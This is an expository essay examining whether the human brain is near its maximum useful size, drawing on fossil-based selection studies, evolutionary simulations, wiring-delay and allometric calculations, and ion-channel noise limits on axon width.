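| Shape, line to Neanderthals | 0.024 | 0.931 | 0.045 | 0 |

*Exploring the evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction* (2026), a University of Tübingen web page announcing the study, says that natural selection cannot explain the trends. This goes too far, because stabilising selection is a kind of natural selection and the models representing it performed best for size. A press release from the university makes the more careful claim that the study gives no evidence that natural selection was insignificant.

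The study also has little power to detect a trend. In its best model for the Neanderthal line, braincase size never changed between the earliest *Homo* and the last Neanderthals. Yet González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, give brain volumes of about 500 to 800 cubic centimetres for *Homo habilis* and 1,600 to 1,700 for several late Neanderthals. The Neanderthal line has only five groups, and the earliest consists of two skulls. When Hubbe and Harvati left out those two skulls, or merged the early and late Neanderthals, the two models that had received no support before became the best supported.

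Before the penalty for complexity, directional selection fitted the main trends in shape slightly better than the other models. That isn't strong evidence for it, because a random walk is the directional model with an average step of zero, so the directional model can never fit worse than a random walk. With so few groups, though, the result depends largely on the penalty.

Studies with a wider scope find more evidence of selection. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* compared humans with all the living apes and found that human skulls had changed about twice as much as a model of random change at a constant rate predicts. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compared four models of relative brain size in human ancestors. The model of accelerating growth fitted best, and the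 model of pure chance fitted worst.

These results are compatible with Hubbe and Harvati's if selection enlarged brains in bursts, because a handful of groups spread over more than two million years would be too few to reveal them. In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) describe the growth as episodic and irregular, and add that it happened independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. A shared cause explains that more easily than chance does.

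Some human relatives evolved smaller brains or never had large ones. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres. It made sophisticated tools and was still alive perhaps 50,000 years ago. Evidently, a species with a brain a third the size of ours could survive for a long time in the right place.

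Hubbe and Harvati suggest that brains grew when constraints on them loosened, for example because people ate more meat and began to cook. In *The Evolution of The Human Skull May Have Been Very Different*, Nield (2026) quotes Hubbe describing culture as a buffer between bodies and their environment. Fire may be an example, since *Thermal constraints on Middle Pleistocene hominin brain evolution and cognition* reports that skull volumes rose markedly after 400,000 years ago, about when hearths became widespread at high latitudes.

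Looser constraints mean lower costs, so Hubbe and Harvati's explanation fits the marginal argument well, despite the headlines about selection mattering less.

### A model in which brains earn their keep

Skull measurements can't show how a larger brain affected its owner's life, so Mauricio González-Forero and his colleagues have tried to find out with a simulation. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) describes the most developed version, which follows females from birth to age 47 in steps of a tenth of a year.

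Each female's energy budget depends on her body size, according to Kleiber's law. She uses some of the energy to maintain her tissues and the rest to grow them. The model has three kinds of tissue: brain, reproductive tissue (ovarian follicles that are nearly ready to release an egg) and the rest of the body. A kilogram of brain needs 313 megajoules a year for maintenance, about ten times as much as a kilogram of the rest of the body. At each age, genes determine how she divides her growth energy among the three tissues.

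The brain also brings energy in. Part of the energy it uses goes into learning and remembering skills, and a more skilled female gets more energy from her surroundings. She does so by solving four kinds of problem:

- ecological, such as foraging alone
- cooperative, such as foraging with a partner
- competitive between individuals, such as outwitting a rival
- competitive between groups, in which two partners take on another pair

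A moderately skilled forager gains little from further learning if its returns diminish strongly, but she keeps benefiting as her skills grow if they diminish only weakly. González-Forero suggests that returns could diminish weakly in a culture that has accumulated a lot of knowledge, although the model doesn't simulate culture.

Mutations slightly change how females divide their energy, and those that increase lifetime reproduction spread. Suppose 60 percent of the problems are ecological, 30 percent are cooperative and 10 percent involve competition between groups, and returns to learning diminish weakly. Adult brains then evolve from about 0.6 kilograms to 1.3 kilograms, the average for a woman today. With 80 percent ecological and 20 percent cooperative problems, they reach the larger Neanderthal size.

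Other mixes reproduce the adult brain and body sizes of *Homo heidelbergensis*, *erectus*, *ergaster* and *habilis*, and, less accurately, those of the much earlier *Australopithecus afarensis*. Only the three largest-brained species, *heidelbergensis*, the Neanderthals and *sapiens*, require weakly diminishing returns. Cooperation makes brains smaller, because a female can rely on her partner's skills instead of spending energy on her own. Competition can start an arms race in brain size, but the energy a large brain uses prevents the race from settling at a human-sized brain.

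These matches are less impressive than they sound. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles explain that the researchers searched for the mix of problems that best reproduced each species' adult brain and body size. The mix has four shares that must add up to 100 percent, so the researchers could adjust three numbers to match only two measurements. Of the model's 23 other parameters, twelve have values estimated directly from data, but the researchers chose five by hand to make growth from birth to adulthood look roughly right.

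The model does only moderately well on the harder test of reproducing how brain size changed over time. On a rough conversion to years, simulated *Homo sapiens* brains take about the right time to reach their modern size, some 2.8 million years. But simulated Neanderthal brains grow far too early, and *Homo habilis* brains fluctuate between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before they settle.

### A by-product of fertility?

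In the 2024 model, large brains evolve as a by-product of selection for fertility. A female's chance of survival is fixed and her fertility is proportional to the number of follicles she has, so selection acts directly only on follicles. Two females with the same number of follicles at every age have the same fitness, whatever the size of their brains.

Brains still get larger because development links them to follicles. A mutation that increases brain growth early in life can lead to more skill, then more energy, and eventually more follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain's size a "spandrel", Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for a by-product of selection on something else.

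Brain size is a by-product in the model, but large brains are still useful because they help supply the energy that the follicles need. The by-product result follows almost directly from how the model defines fitness, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles concede that it is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". If more skilled females also lived longer in the model, there would be direct selection for skill.

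The marginal argument doesn't require direct selection on the brain, because the benefit kI(b) covers every way a more capable brain leads to more descendants, including by bringing in food used to produce offspring. González-Forero calls this broader effect total selection. In his model, it favours larger brains early in the simulated expansion.

The model's account of where evolution stops is a more serious challenge to the idea of a fitness optimum. Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape where each point is a combination of traits, and a population climbs until it reaches the top of a hill. In González-Forero's model, development makes only some combinations possible, and these form a path across the landscape. The population can move only along this path, so it stops at the path's highest point even if the ground beside the path is still rising.

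The fitness landscape in the brain model has no peak, because more follicles always increase fitness. Altering the mix of problems or the returns to learning changes the path the population follows, and so the brain size at which it stops evolving, but not the direction in which fitness increases.

At the end of the simulated evolution of *Homo sapiens*, slightly smaller brains would typically increase fitness, but they don't evolve because no gene in the model controls brain size by itself. Genes control how much effort goes into growing each tissue at each age, and by then almost no change to that effort would raise fitness. The simulated human brain is thus a little larger than would be optimal if brain size could change on its own, but very nearly optimal given the changes that mutations can produce.

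The brain size that evolves also depends on the ancestor. When González-Forero simulated evolution under the *Homo sapiens* conditions from an ancestor that grew only a small body, the brain disappeared. Evolution can therefore stop at two or more brain sizes under the same conditions. A real population might likewise have stopped at one brain size even though a larger one would have given higher fitness, because it could not reach the larger size by small steps.

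González-Forero simplified a great deal to make the calculation manageable. The model has no males, and daughters are clones of their mothers apart from rare mutations. Survival is constant, so a cleverer female is no better at avoiding predators. Brain size at birth can't evolve, so the model leaves out the problem of fitting a larger head through the pelvis.

The Konrad Lorenz Institute, where González-Forero works, cautions that confirming the by-product idea would at least require comparing the model with others that include selection for cognition. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents one such model, in which selection favours brains for their ability to store and manage knowledge. Until someone tests such models against the same fossils, the 2024 result shows only that brains could have grown without direct selection for intelligence.

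There is also a dispute over how new the idea is. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say their findings agree with the "extended evolutionary synthesis", a school that gives development a larger role in directing evolution. Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, argue that this school has contributed little to the study of human evolution except position papers. That criticism hardly applies to González-Forero's model, which is explicit. Roseman and Auerbach also point out that standard evolutionary theory has studied developmental constraints for decades, so accepting the model wouldn't require abandoning standard theory.

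### What if the brain is not at its optimum?

Selection probably held human brain size near an optimum for at least part of the past few hundred thousand years. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth more dangerous, and a lack of variation probably doesn't explain a long standstill. Gingerich infers from the fossil series that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation. If every change had been in the same direction, the entire increase of the past 3.2 million years would have taken about 90 generations. Some of that 0.15 must be noise, since many of the dates have only one or two skulls, but even a rate a hundred times lower would have left plenty of time for brain size to change.

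The evidence for a fitness optimum is that larger brains have known costs and that brain size in the fossil record stayed roughly level for a period whose length is disputed. Nobody has shown that people with somewhat larger brains left fewer descendants in any ancient population. It is therefore reasonable to treat the fitness optimum as the leading explanation, but not as an established fact.

If the human brain is not at a fitness optimum, the consequences depend on why. Brains may still have been growing under selection 10,000 years ago, as Gingerich's series suggests. In that case, the optimum was larger than the size they had reached, and a more capable brain on the primate plan was certainly possible. If brains had instead overshot the optimum and then shrunk, our ancestors evidently had working brains larger than selection favoured. If brains did not reach the optimum because the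 available mutations could not take them there, different mutations might.

None of these possibilities supports the claim that a much more intelligent brain is physically impossible. But if drift or development stopped the growth, the marginal argument no longer applies, and the present size of the human brain isn't evidence for or against the benefits of a larger one. Whether a larger brain would be more capable depends on how wiring, signal delays and energy use change as a brain grows.

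## What do the calculations of a maximum brain size show?

The best-known claims that the human brain is near a limit rest on two calculations. In 1995 three telecommunications engineers treated the brain as a network that has to search its memory quickly, and calculated how large such a network should be. In 2001 Michel Hofman took the proportions of living primate brains and extended them to brains much larger than any primate has. Both calculations start from the problem that wiring has to take up a larger share of a brain as the brain gets larger.

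### The wiring problem

If every unit in a network had a separate line to every other unit, ten units would need 90 one-way lines, twenty would need 380, and U units would need U(U − 1), which is close to the square of U. A brain that grew this way would soon be almost all axon. The axons would also get longer, so signals would take longer to arrive.

Ringo (1991) concluded from a model in *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size* that each neuron must contact a smaller share of the others as a brain grows. Even so, the wiring grows faster than the tissue it connects. According to Hofman, the human cerebrum has six times as many insulated axons as a rhesus monkey's but only three times as many processing units.

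Estimates of how fast the share falls differ widely. Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, compared brains from mouse to whale and estimated that the share falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of grey matter volume, so it halves when the volume grows eightfold. Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, estimated that it falls in inverse proportion to the 0.8 power of the volume. A human brain has about 615 times the volume of a rat's, so the human share is 170 times smaller than the rat's by Karbowski's exponent, but only eight or nine times smaller by Changizi's. The two disagree because they assume different numbers of neurons in a large cortex.

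A signal can arrive in a few steps instead of through a direct link, and the number of steps seems to grow very little with brain size. Changizi estimates about two steps for brains from mouse to whale. Karbowski also finds about two steps between cortical areas (patches of cortex that specialise in particular tasks) in rats, cats and macaques. Karbowski estimates that the chance of a direct link between two areas falls only from 0.30 in a mouse to 0.08 in a human, although the human has about 6,000 times as much grey matter.

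*Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) compared brain scans of 14 primate species whose brains cover a 350-fold range in size. Larger brains had a smaller share of the possible connections, and long-range connections were especially sparse. Even when the researchers gave every species' network the same density of connections, signals in larger brains had to take more steps, and neighbouring regions formed tighter clusters. The left and right halves of larger brains also differed more in their wiring. Puxeddu (2024) likewise concluded that space restricts wiring more tightly in larger mammal brains.

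Karbowski's exponents suggest that a brain twice the size would have about 32 percent more cortical areas. Two areas picked at random would be about 18 percent less likely to have a direct link, and signals between areas would take about 15 percent longer. Whether a slower brain with more specialised parts is better depends on the measure, so anyone who wants to calculate a maximum has to choose a measure.

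### Memory compared per second

The engineers Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, define an intelligent system as one that compares its present situation with memories of past ones. They measure its intelligence by how much memory it can compare in a given time, and deliberately leave out whether it uses clever methods to choose a response. They treat each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, as a unit of memory, and require that an incoming signal be able to reach every synapse.

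The first calculation tests whether a larger brain would overheat. Blood carries the heat away, and blood vessels fill about 7 percent of the brain. In the model, that share doubles each time the brain's diameter doubles. After three doublings, the vessels would take up about half the space, but the brain would have some 250 times as much working tissue as ours. The need for cooling therefore does not limit the brain to its present size.

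The limit they did find comes from delay. Let M be the number of synapses and I the interconnectivity, the number of others to which each is directly connected. A signal reaches I synapses in one step, I² in two steps and so on, so the number of steps it needs to reach all M is

P = log M / log I

The number of connecting paths is

N = IM/2

Raising I reduces the number of steps. It also adds paths, which make the brain larger, so signals have further to travel. Cochrane and colleagues assume that each step takes 2 milliseconds at a synapse, that signals travel along axons at 10 metres per second, and that a brain's diameter grows with the cube root of its number of paths. They illustrate the trade-off with three brains, each with 10¹⁵ synapses:

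| Brain | I | Steps | Time at synapses | Published diameter | Diameter by the cube-root rule | Crossing time by that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 0.6 cm | 0.6 ms |
| Human | 10,000 | 4 | 8 ms | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 ms |
| Fully connected | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 460 m | 46 s |

The published diameters of the binary and fully connected brains don't follow from the cube-root rule. The binary brain has one five-thousandth as many paths as the human brain, and the cube root of 5,000 is about 17, so its diameter should be a seventeenth of 10 centimetres, or about 0.6 centimetres. The fully connected brain has 100 billion times as many paths as the human brain, so it should be about 4,600 times as wide.

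The rule itself also underestimates the size of highly connected brains, because the paths in a wider brain are longer as well as more numerous and so take up more room. If we account for the extra length, diameter grows with the square root of the number of paths, and the fully connected brain would be 32 kilometres across.

Despite these errors, a brain at either extreme would still be slow. Signals lose too much time at synapses if there are very few connections, and too much time travelling between neurons if there are far too many.

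But the formulas give the lowest total time, about 14.6 milliseconds, when I is around 900, which would mean a brain with less than a tenth of the human volume. At the human value of 10,000, the total is 17.5 milliseconds, with 7.5 at synapses (before rounding the steps up to four) and 10 in transit.

Cochrane and colleagues reached a different answer because they looked for the point where the two delays are equal, which is near the human value, rather than the point where the total delay is shortest. They also point out that both delays are close to the duration of a nerve pulse, about 10 milliseconds, and argue that a control system should ideally finish its processing within one pulse. It isn't clear why it should, since they estimate that a person takes about 100 milliseconds to see a threat, recognise it and start to move.

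The number of synapses hardly affects these results. The paper uses 10¹⁴ in one place and 10¹⁵ in another, but because P depends on the logarithm of M, the difference is only a quarter of a step. The speed of axons matters more. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) stimulated the brains of 17 patients through implanted electrodes and timed the signals in four major bundles of axons. Most connections were slow, and a few were very fast. *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008) reports a similar mixture across mammals, with white matter shifting as brains get larger towards thick, fast axons, the fastest of which cross the neocortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. A single speed for every axon is therefore a crude assumption, and a large brain can keep its most urgent signals fast without thickening all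 its axons.

### How much would a larger brain gain?

Cochrane and colleagues varied I from 2 to 100,000 and axon speed from 1 to 400 metres per second. Performance formed a broad plateau. The best brain had about twice the volume of the human brain, which performed 20 to 30 percent below it. The best brain therefore performed 25 to 43 percent better than the human brain. However, they conclude that humans are within 10 to 20 percent of the maximum, and they do not explain why this figure differs from their results.

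They also give a simpler argument for small gains. In axons insulated with myelin, a fatty substance, signal speed is roughly proportional to thickness. An axon twice as thick carries signals twice as fast but takes up four times as much space. A brain of four times the volume is 1.59 times as wide, so a signal that travels twice as fast crosses it in about 79 percent of the original time. Quadrupling the brain's volume therefore makes it only about 25 percent faster, and they reduce this to 15 percent to allow for the extra blood vessels.

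Even 25 percent is optimistic, because the calculation again ignores the extra length of the axons. If every axon became twice as thick and twice as long, the brain would be eight times as large and a signal would take just as long to cross it. Thicker axons also use more energy even when idle, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*. Thickening axons therefore looks like a poor way to make a brain think faster.

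A weakness of this argument is that all the added volume goes into thicker axons, so the larger brain has no more memory than the smaller one. The plateau has the same weakness, since the engineers varied connections and speed but not the number of synapses, even though they define intelligence partly by how much memory a brain compares.

Suppose the extra space holds more synapses instead, each as well connected as before. A brain with twice as many synapses has twice the volume and, by the cube-root rule, is 26 percent wider. A signal needs about 20 milliseconds to reach all of them, compared with 17.5 in the human brain. The brain compares twice as much memory in slightly more time, so the amount compared per second rises by about 70 percent. If the volume of the longer axons is included, the brain would have to be nearly three times as large, and the gain would be about 60 percent.

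This measure also doesn't peak at any particular size. Delay grows more slowly than memory, so by the engineers' definition, adding synapses keeps making a brain more intelligent until something outside the formulas, such as blood supply, stops the increase.

Cochrane and colleagues list reaction time among the limits on brain size, and they could reply that an animal can't wait while its brain searches a larger memory. A larger brain might therefore reduce fitness, because a slow reaction can get an animal killed, but slow reactions don't prevent a larger brain from solving harder problems when it has time to think.

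The calculations also make large brains look worse than they need to be by requiring that every signal be able to reach every synapse. Recognising a face, for example, doesn't require searching through what one knows about swimming. The scans by Ardesch and colleagues suggest that larger primate brains do more of their work within local clusters, which shortens the paths that signals use most often.

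### Hofman's curves

Hofman (2001), in *Brain evolution in hominids*, argued that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". He estimated the maximum from anatomy. He found that among monkeys, apes and humans, grey matter grows with the 0.985 power of brain volume and white matter with the 1.241 power. When brain volume doubles, grey matter slightly less than doubles, while white matter increases to 2.36 times its original volume.

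Subtracting both from the whole brain leaves the subcortical volume, which includes the cerebellum and the brainstem. With V for brain volume and a and b for constants, it is

S = V − aV^0.985 − bV^1.241

S rises with brain size at first, but white matter grows faster than the brain as a whole, so it eventually takes space from everything else. Hofman's curve peaks at a brain volume of 3,575 cubic centimetres, where S is 366, and falls to zero at about 8,750 cubic centimetres. A primate brain of that size would consist entirely of cortex and its wiring.

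Those figures are enough to calculate the constants and, from them, the rest of the curve. The volumes below are in cubic centimetres, and the chimpanzee and human rows show the curves' predictions for brains of those sizes.

| Whole brain | Cortical grey matter | Cortical white matter | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (chimpanzee) | 185 | 106 | 109 |
| 1,350 (human) | 613 | 481 | 256 |
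| 3,575 | 1,600 | 1,609 | 366 |
| 8,750 | 3,864 | 4,886 | 0 |

Hofman says that modern humans are at "about two-third of that maximum". This fits the height of the curve, which is subcortical volume, since the human value of 256 is 70 percent of 366, the largest that the primate plan allows. It can't refer to brain size, because 1,350 is only 38 percent of 3,575.

It is much less clear why subcortical volume should measure processing power. Hofman reasons that as the cortex grows and the structures beneath it shrink, the brain would integrate information less well. Very large brains might then be less capable despite having more cortical neurons. That is plausible near 8,750 cubic centimetres, where the brain would have no brainstem to control breathing, but it doesn't show that capability peaks at 3,575 cubic centimetres.

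Nothing special happens to the balance between the cortex and the rest of the brain at that size. On these curves, the share of the brain outside the cortex keeps falling as brains get larger, from 27 percent at chimpanzee size to 19 percent at human size and 10 percent at the peak. The fall from chimpanzee size to human size evidently did not make us worse at thinking. A brain at the peak has 2.6 times as much cortical grey matter as ours, and the amount is still increasing with brain size. Hofman himself uses the circuits in this grey matter as his measure of intelligence.

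The curve also conflicts with another of Hofman's observations before it reaches the peak. He reports that the cerebellum alone makes up about 10 to 15 percent of brain mass across mammalian groups, but at 3,575 cubic centimetres the curve leaves only 10 percent for the cerebellum, the brainstem and everything else outside the cortex. A real primate lineage would probably have departed from the curve by that size.

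Mammals do seem to depart from such trends. *Digitized endocasts and brains*, a comparison of fossil and living animals, found that as brains become larger relative to bodies, the neocortex's share of the brain's surface levels off at about 80 percent. Hofman's calculations use volume rather than surface area, but this plateau doesn't support extrapolating to a brain made up entirely of cortex.

Even if subcortical volume is the right measure, "nearly reached" is a generous description of how close humans are to the peak. The peak is 110 cubic centimetres above the human value, which is 147 above that of a chimpanzee-sized brain, so the remaining distance is about three-quarters of the distance from chimpanzee to human. It is smaller in proportional terms, since the human value is 2.3 times the chimpanzee's, but the peak is still 1.4 times the human value.

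### How firm is 3,575?

The location of the peak depends heavily on the white matter exponent. Hofman puts it at 1.241, with an uncertainty of 0.02. If human proportions stay fixed and the exponent changes by that much, the peak moves to about 3,100 or 4,300 cubic centimetres. Karbowski lists published exponents from 1.22 to 1.33 for the growth of white matter relative to grey, and attributes the differences to the choice of species. Hofman's own figures imply 1.26. The full range of published exponents would put the peak anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,200 cubic centimetres.

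All these values are well above the human size. The peak would fall to 1,350 cubic centimetres only if white matter grew with about the 1.55 power of brain volume, much faster than any of the published figures suggest. The conclusion that the primate curves peak above the human size is therefore much safer than the particular figure of 3,575.

Other groups of animals have different curves. In rodents, according to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, white matter volume grows with roughly the square of the number of cortical neurons, and the axons also thicken quickly.

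Sperm whales are a more striking exception. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that their brains weigh up to 9,200 grams, which is roughly 8,900 cubic centimetres. That is slightly more than the size at which Hofman's primate would have no room for a brainstem, yet sperm whales have one. The limit therefore applies to brains built on the primate plan, not to brains in general. The size of sperm whales' brains doesn't show that they are more intelligent than people.

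Hofman also cites an earlier estimate, made by Prothero and Sundsten in 1984. They modelled a folded brain as a cube covered with straight ridges. Nerve fibres going to or from a fold have to pass through its base, which Prothero and Sundsten called the gyral window. As the brain grows, more folding adds cortical surface, but narrower folds have narrower bases. In their model, the total area of these windows peaks at a brain size of 2,800 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, the cortex keeps growing while the room for the fibres that connect it shrinks.

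The gyral window at least describes the access between cortex and long-distance wiring that a brain needs. But the peak in window size doesn't mark the most capable brain, because a somewhat larger brain could do more with its extra cortex even if its windows were slightly smaller. The model also assumes that folds keep their present form.

### A peak at two or three times our size

All three estimates of the best brain size are well above the human volume of 1,350 cubic centimetres. Cochrane and colleagues put it at twice our volume, or about 2,700, Prothero and Sundsten at 2,800, and Hofman at 3,575. If any of these estimates is right, our brains are smaller than the design maximum, and the limit it calculates is not what kept them from growing larger.

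Hofman doesn't claim that fitness explains the maximum either. He thinks that the body could evolve to supply more blood to a larger brain, and that heat and energy alone would not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. He also thinks the pelvis and the dangers of birth are unlikely to set the limit, because so much of the human brain's growth already happens after birth. These judgements are reasonable in an estimate of what the primate plan could produce, but they leave open whether a mother with a larger-brained child would have had as many descendants as her neighbours.

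Wiring may still have helped stop brains from growing larger. Longer delays and bulkier white matter reduce the benefit of each extra cubic centimetre, which lowers the fitness-optimal size even when a larger brain would be more capable.

There is little direct evidence that wiring has restrained real brains in this way. Among the largest mammals, brain size rises less steeply with body size than it does among smaller ones. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* tested whether inefficient wiring could be the reason and found that, in 104 species, the average number of steps between parts of the brain didn't account for the flattening. The paper describes this result as preliminary. The result also concerns only the relation between brain size and body size, so wiring could still matter for how well a large brain thinks.

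The best argument that we are near a ceiling is that the remaining gains are small. If doubling the brain's size improves its performance by about a quarter, humans are near the maximum in capability, though far from it in size. Cochrane and colleagues stress that their plateau is broad, so errors in their assumptions would make little difference. Small gains would also explain why selection stopped favouring larger brains, since they would not outweigh the extra food and risk.

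But the results of their formulas also change little below human size. A brain with the same number of synapses and only enough connections to fill a chimpanzee-sized skull would have a total delay of about 15 milliseconds, slightly shorter than ours. A measure that barely distinguishes a human brain from one less than a third as large is a poor guide to what a brain twice as large could do. Nobody has shown how a 25 percent improvement in this measure would affect a person's ability to solve problems.

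The engineers also argue that genetic engineering could not make a tenfold difference, because it would have to improve axons, synapses, nerve pulses and the energy supply all at once. This is mostly right if we consider only speed. Total delay is the time at synapses plus the time in transit, so cutting it to a tenth requires large improvements in both. Smaller gains are possible by improving just one. For example, doubling the speed of axons alone would reduce the total from 17.5 milliseconds to 12.5. The number of synapses could also still grow.

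Above all, both calculations keep the design of the brain constant. Cochrane and colleagues describe their result as a limit on any "neuron-based system", but they assume human synapses, one level of interconnectivity throughout the brain and signals that must be able to reach every part of it. Other arrangements of neurons might do better, and living brains already differ in more than size. In *Beyond scaling*, Werbos and Wack (2026) propose that rodents, primates, humans and whales have four different architectures, and that intelligence rose through reorganisation as well as growth. Their scheme is speculative, but Hofman also accepts that new structures could evolve or existing areas could become more specialised. A curve fitted to today's primates cannot predict how capable such a brain would be.

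## How close are neurons to the physical limits of their own parts?

Brains are made of neurons, so a limit on the neuron's parts would apply to any arrangement that animals might evolve. The best-supported limit of this kind is on the width of axons. Thinner axons would let the same skull hold more connections or more neurons, but below a certain width, random noise makes an axon useless for signalling.

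### Why thin axons misfire

An axon carries signals as pulses of voltage. Its membrane contains ion channels, protein gates that let ions (charged atoms) through when open. If the voltage at one point rises past a threshold, many sodium channels open there and sodium ions rush in. This raises the voltage further and sends current along the axon, which opens the channels in the next stretch.

Each channel is a single molecule jostled by heat, so the voltage changes only the odds that it opens, and sometimes a channel opens without a signal. In a thick axon this does nothing, because the axon has many other channels and the current drains away along its wide interior. A thin axon has fewer channels, and its interior resists current more strongly, so charge builds up near the open channel. Faisal and Laughlin (2002), in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, found that in axons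 narrower than about 100 nanometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre), one channel that stays open long enough can push the voltage past the threshold and make the axon send a false pulse.

They found this by simulation, because such thin fibres are difficult to record from. The program treats each channel as a molecule that switches at random between several states, with odds that depend on the voltage around it. In 2002 they simulated axons without myelin, with 60 sodium channels per square micrometre of membrane. At that density, each micrometre of the axon's length has about 19 channels if the axon is 100 nanometres wide, and about 190 if it is 1 micrometre wide.

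The best-known version of this work is *Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring* (2005), by Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin. It covers a squid axon at 6.3 °C and an axon from a rodent's cortex at about 36 °C. *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, gives critical diameters of 150 nanometres for the mammal and 200 for the squid. Another BioNumbers passage puts the onset at 150 to 300 nanometres, defined as the point where an axon produces more than one false pulse every 50 seconds.

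The rate of false pulses rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner. Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated a squid axon 200 nanometres wide in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* and found about one false pulse a second. They put the width at which false pulses disrupt communication at 80 to 100 nanometres. The 2002 simulations produced more than five a second below 100 nanometres. Neurons in the cortex average only a few real pulses a second, so false ones would be at least as common.

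Press accounts later gave the lower limit on axon width as 150 to 200 nanometres. False pulses begin to appear at that width, but an axon can still carry signals at about half of it.

### How thin are real axons?

Castelvecchi wrote in the Scientific American article *Faster, Smaller, Better* that nature seems to have made axons nearly as thin as they can be. This is true of the thinnest known fibres, which are about 100 nanometres wide, and some of the fibres that carry pain signals are 100 to 200. But the local branches of pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex, average about 300 nanometres. An axon three times as wide as the limit has nine times the cross-section, so ordinary cortical axons are much thicker than the thinnest that could work.

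The match between the simulated limit and the thinnest real fibres is good evidence that noise constrains how thin an axon can be, but noise may not be the only constraint. A thin axon also has to hold mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. *Mitochondria delay action potential propagation* modelled axons from canary brains and found that pulses slow to about half their speed where a mitochondrion fills much of a thin axon.

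Noise also degrades signals in axons well above the limit, though axons wider than 500 nanometres are reliable. In the 2007 simulations, over two millimetres of a 200-nanometre axon, the variation in pulse timing grew from about 0.4 to 0.6 milliseconds, and the information carried by each pulse fell from about 3.5 to 2.6 bits. Fewer than 1 percent of pulses failed to arrive, even in the thinnest axons that worked. Neishabouri and Faisal (2014), in *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, found that noise in thin axons also changes the height and length of pulses, which affects how strongly they act on the next cell.

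An axon works gradually less well as it gets thinner, and fails completely only near 100 nanometres. An animal could therefore benefit from axons wider than the minimum that works.

### What a wider axon gains

Wider axons are also faster. In an unmyelinated axon, speed rises with the square root of width (Chklovskii and Stepanyants, *Branching Law for Axons*), so doubling the width raises the speed by about 40 percent. It also doubles the area of membrane per millimetre, so each pulse lets in about twice as many ions and the cell needs about twice the energy to pump them out again. The axon's volume quadruples. To double the speed of an unmyelinated axon, an animal would need four times the width, about four times the energy per pulse and sixteen times the volume.

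Myelin lets an axon carry pulses faster with much less added volume. It covers the axon except at small gaps, and the axon renews the pulse only at those gaps. With myelin, doubling the speed takes four times the volume, as in Cochrane's calculation, instead of sixteen.

*Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* traced a shift towards thick, fast axons in larger brains, from shrews to whales. Larger brains also have a higher proportion of myelinated axons and fewer unmyelinated ones, which are compact but slow and use a lot of energy. Even so, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that the average width of long-distance axons rises only weakly with brain size, and that the thickest 5 percent account for most of the rise. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014) measured myelinated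 axons from 160 to 9,000 nanometres wide in human white matter.

The main reason for this variety may be how much information each axon has to carry, rather than speed alone. Perge, Niven and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Why do axons differ in caliber?* after surveying 16 groups of fibres in guinea pigs, rats, monkeys, locusts and octopuses. An axon's width seems to rise in proportion to the rate at which it sends pulses. They therefore estimate that doubling an axon's information rate would more than quadruple its volume and energy use. Energy use rises faster here than in the calculation above because a wider axon sends more pulses and also uses more energy on each one.

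Two thin axons can carry the same information as one thick axon for less than half the energy and space. Perge and colleagues suggest that thick axons exist because the receiving cells can't efficiently combine some kinds of information from several low-rate axons, and that each axon otherwise sends information at the lowest rate the animal can accept. If so, most axons are as wide as their job requires, and few are at a physical limit.

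### From the part to the whole

The minimum width applies to axons with channels like those in living animals, and it depends partly on how much current passes through one open channel. In standard cable theory, a channel that passed half as much current would disturb the voltage by the same amount in an axon 37 percent thinner, which would lower a limit of 100 nanometres to about 63. The noise persisted when Faisal and Laughlin varied the properties of the channels and membrane by up to 50 percent. The limit is therefore robust for existing neurons, but a very different channel protein could change it.

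Temperature matters too, although animals can't do much about it. Absolute temperature is only 11 percent higher for the rodent axon, at 36 °C, than for the squid axon, at 6.3 °C. The colder squid axon had the greater critical width. That may be because channels open and close more slowly in the cold, so a channel that opens by chance stays open longer, but the two axons also differ in other ways.

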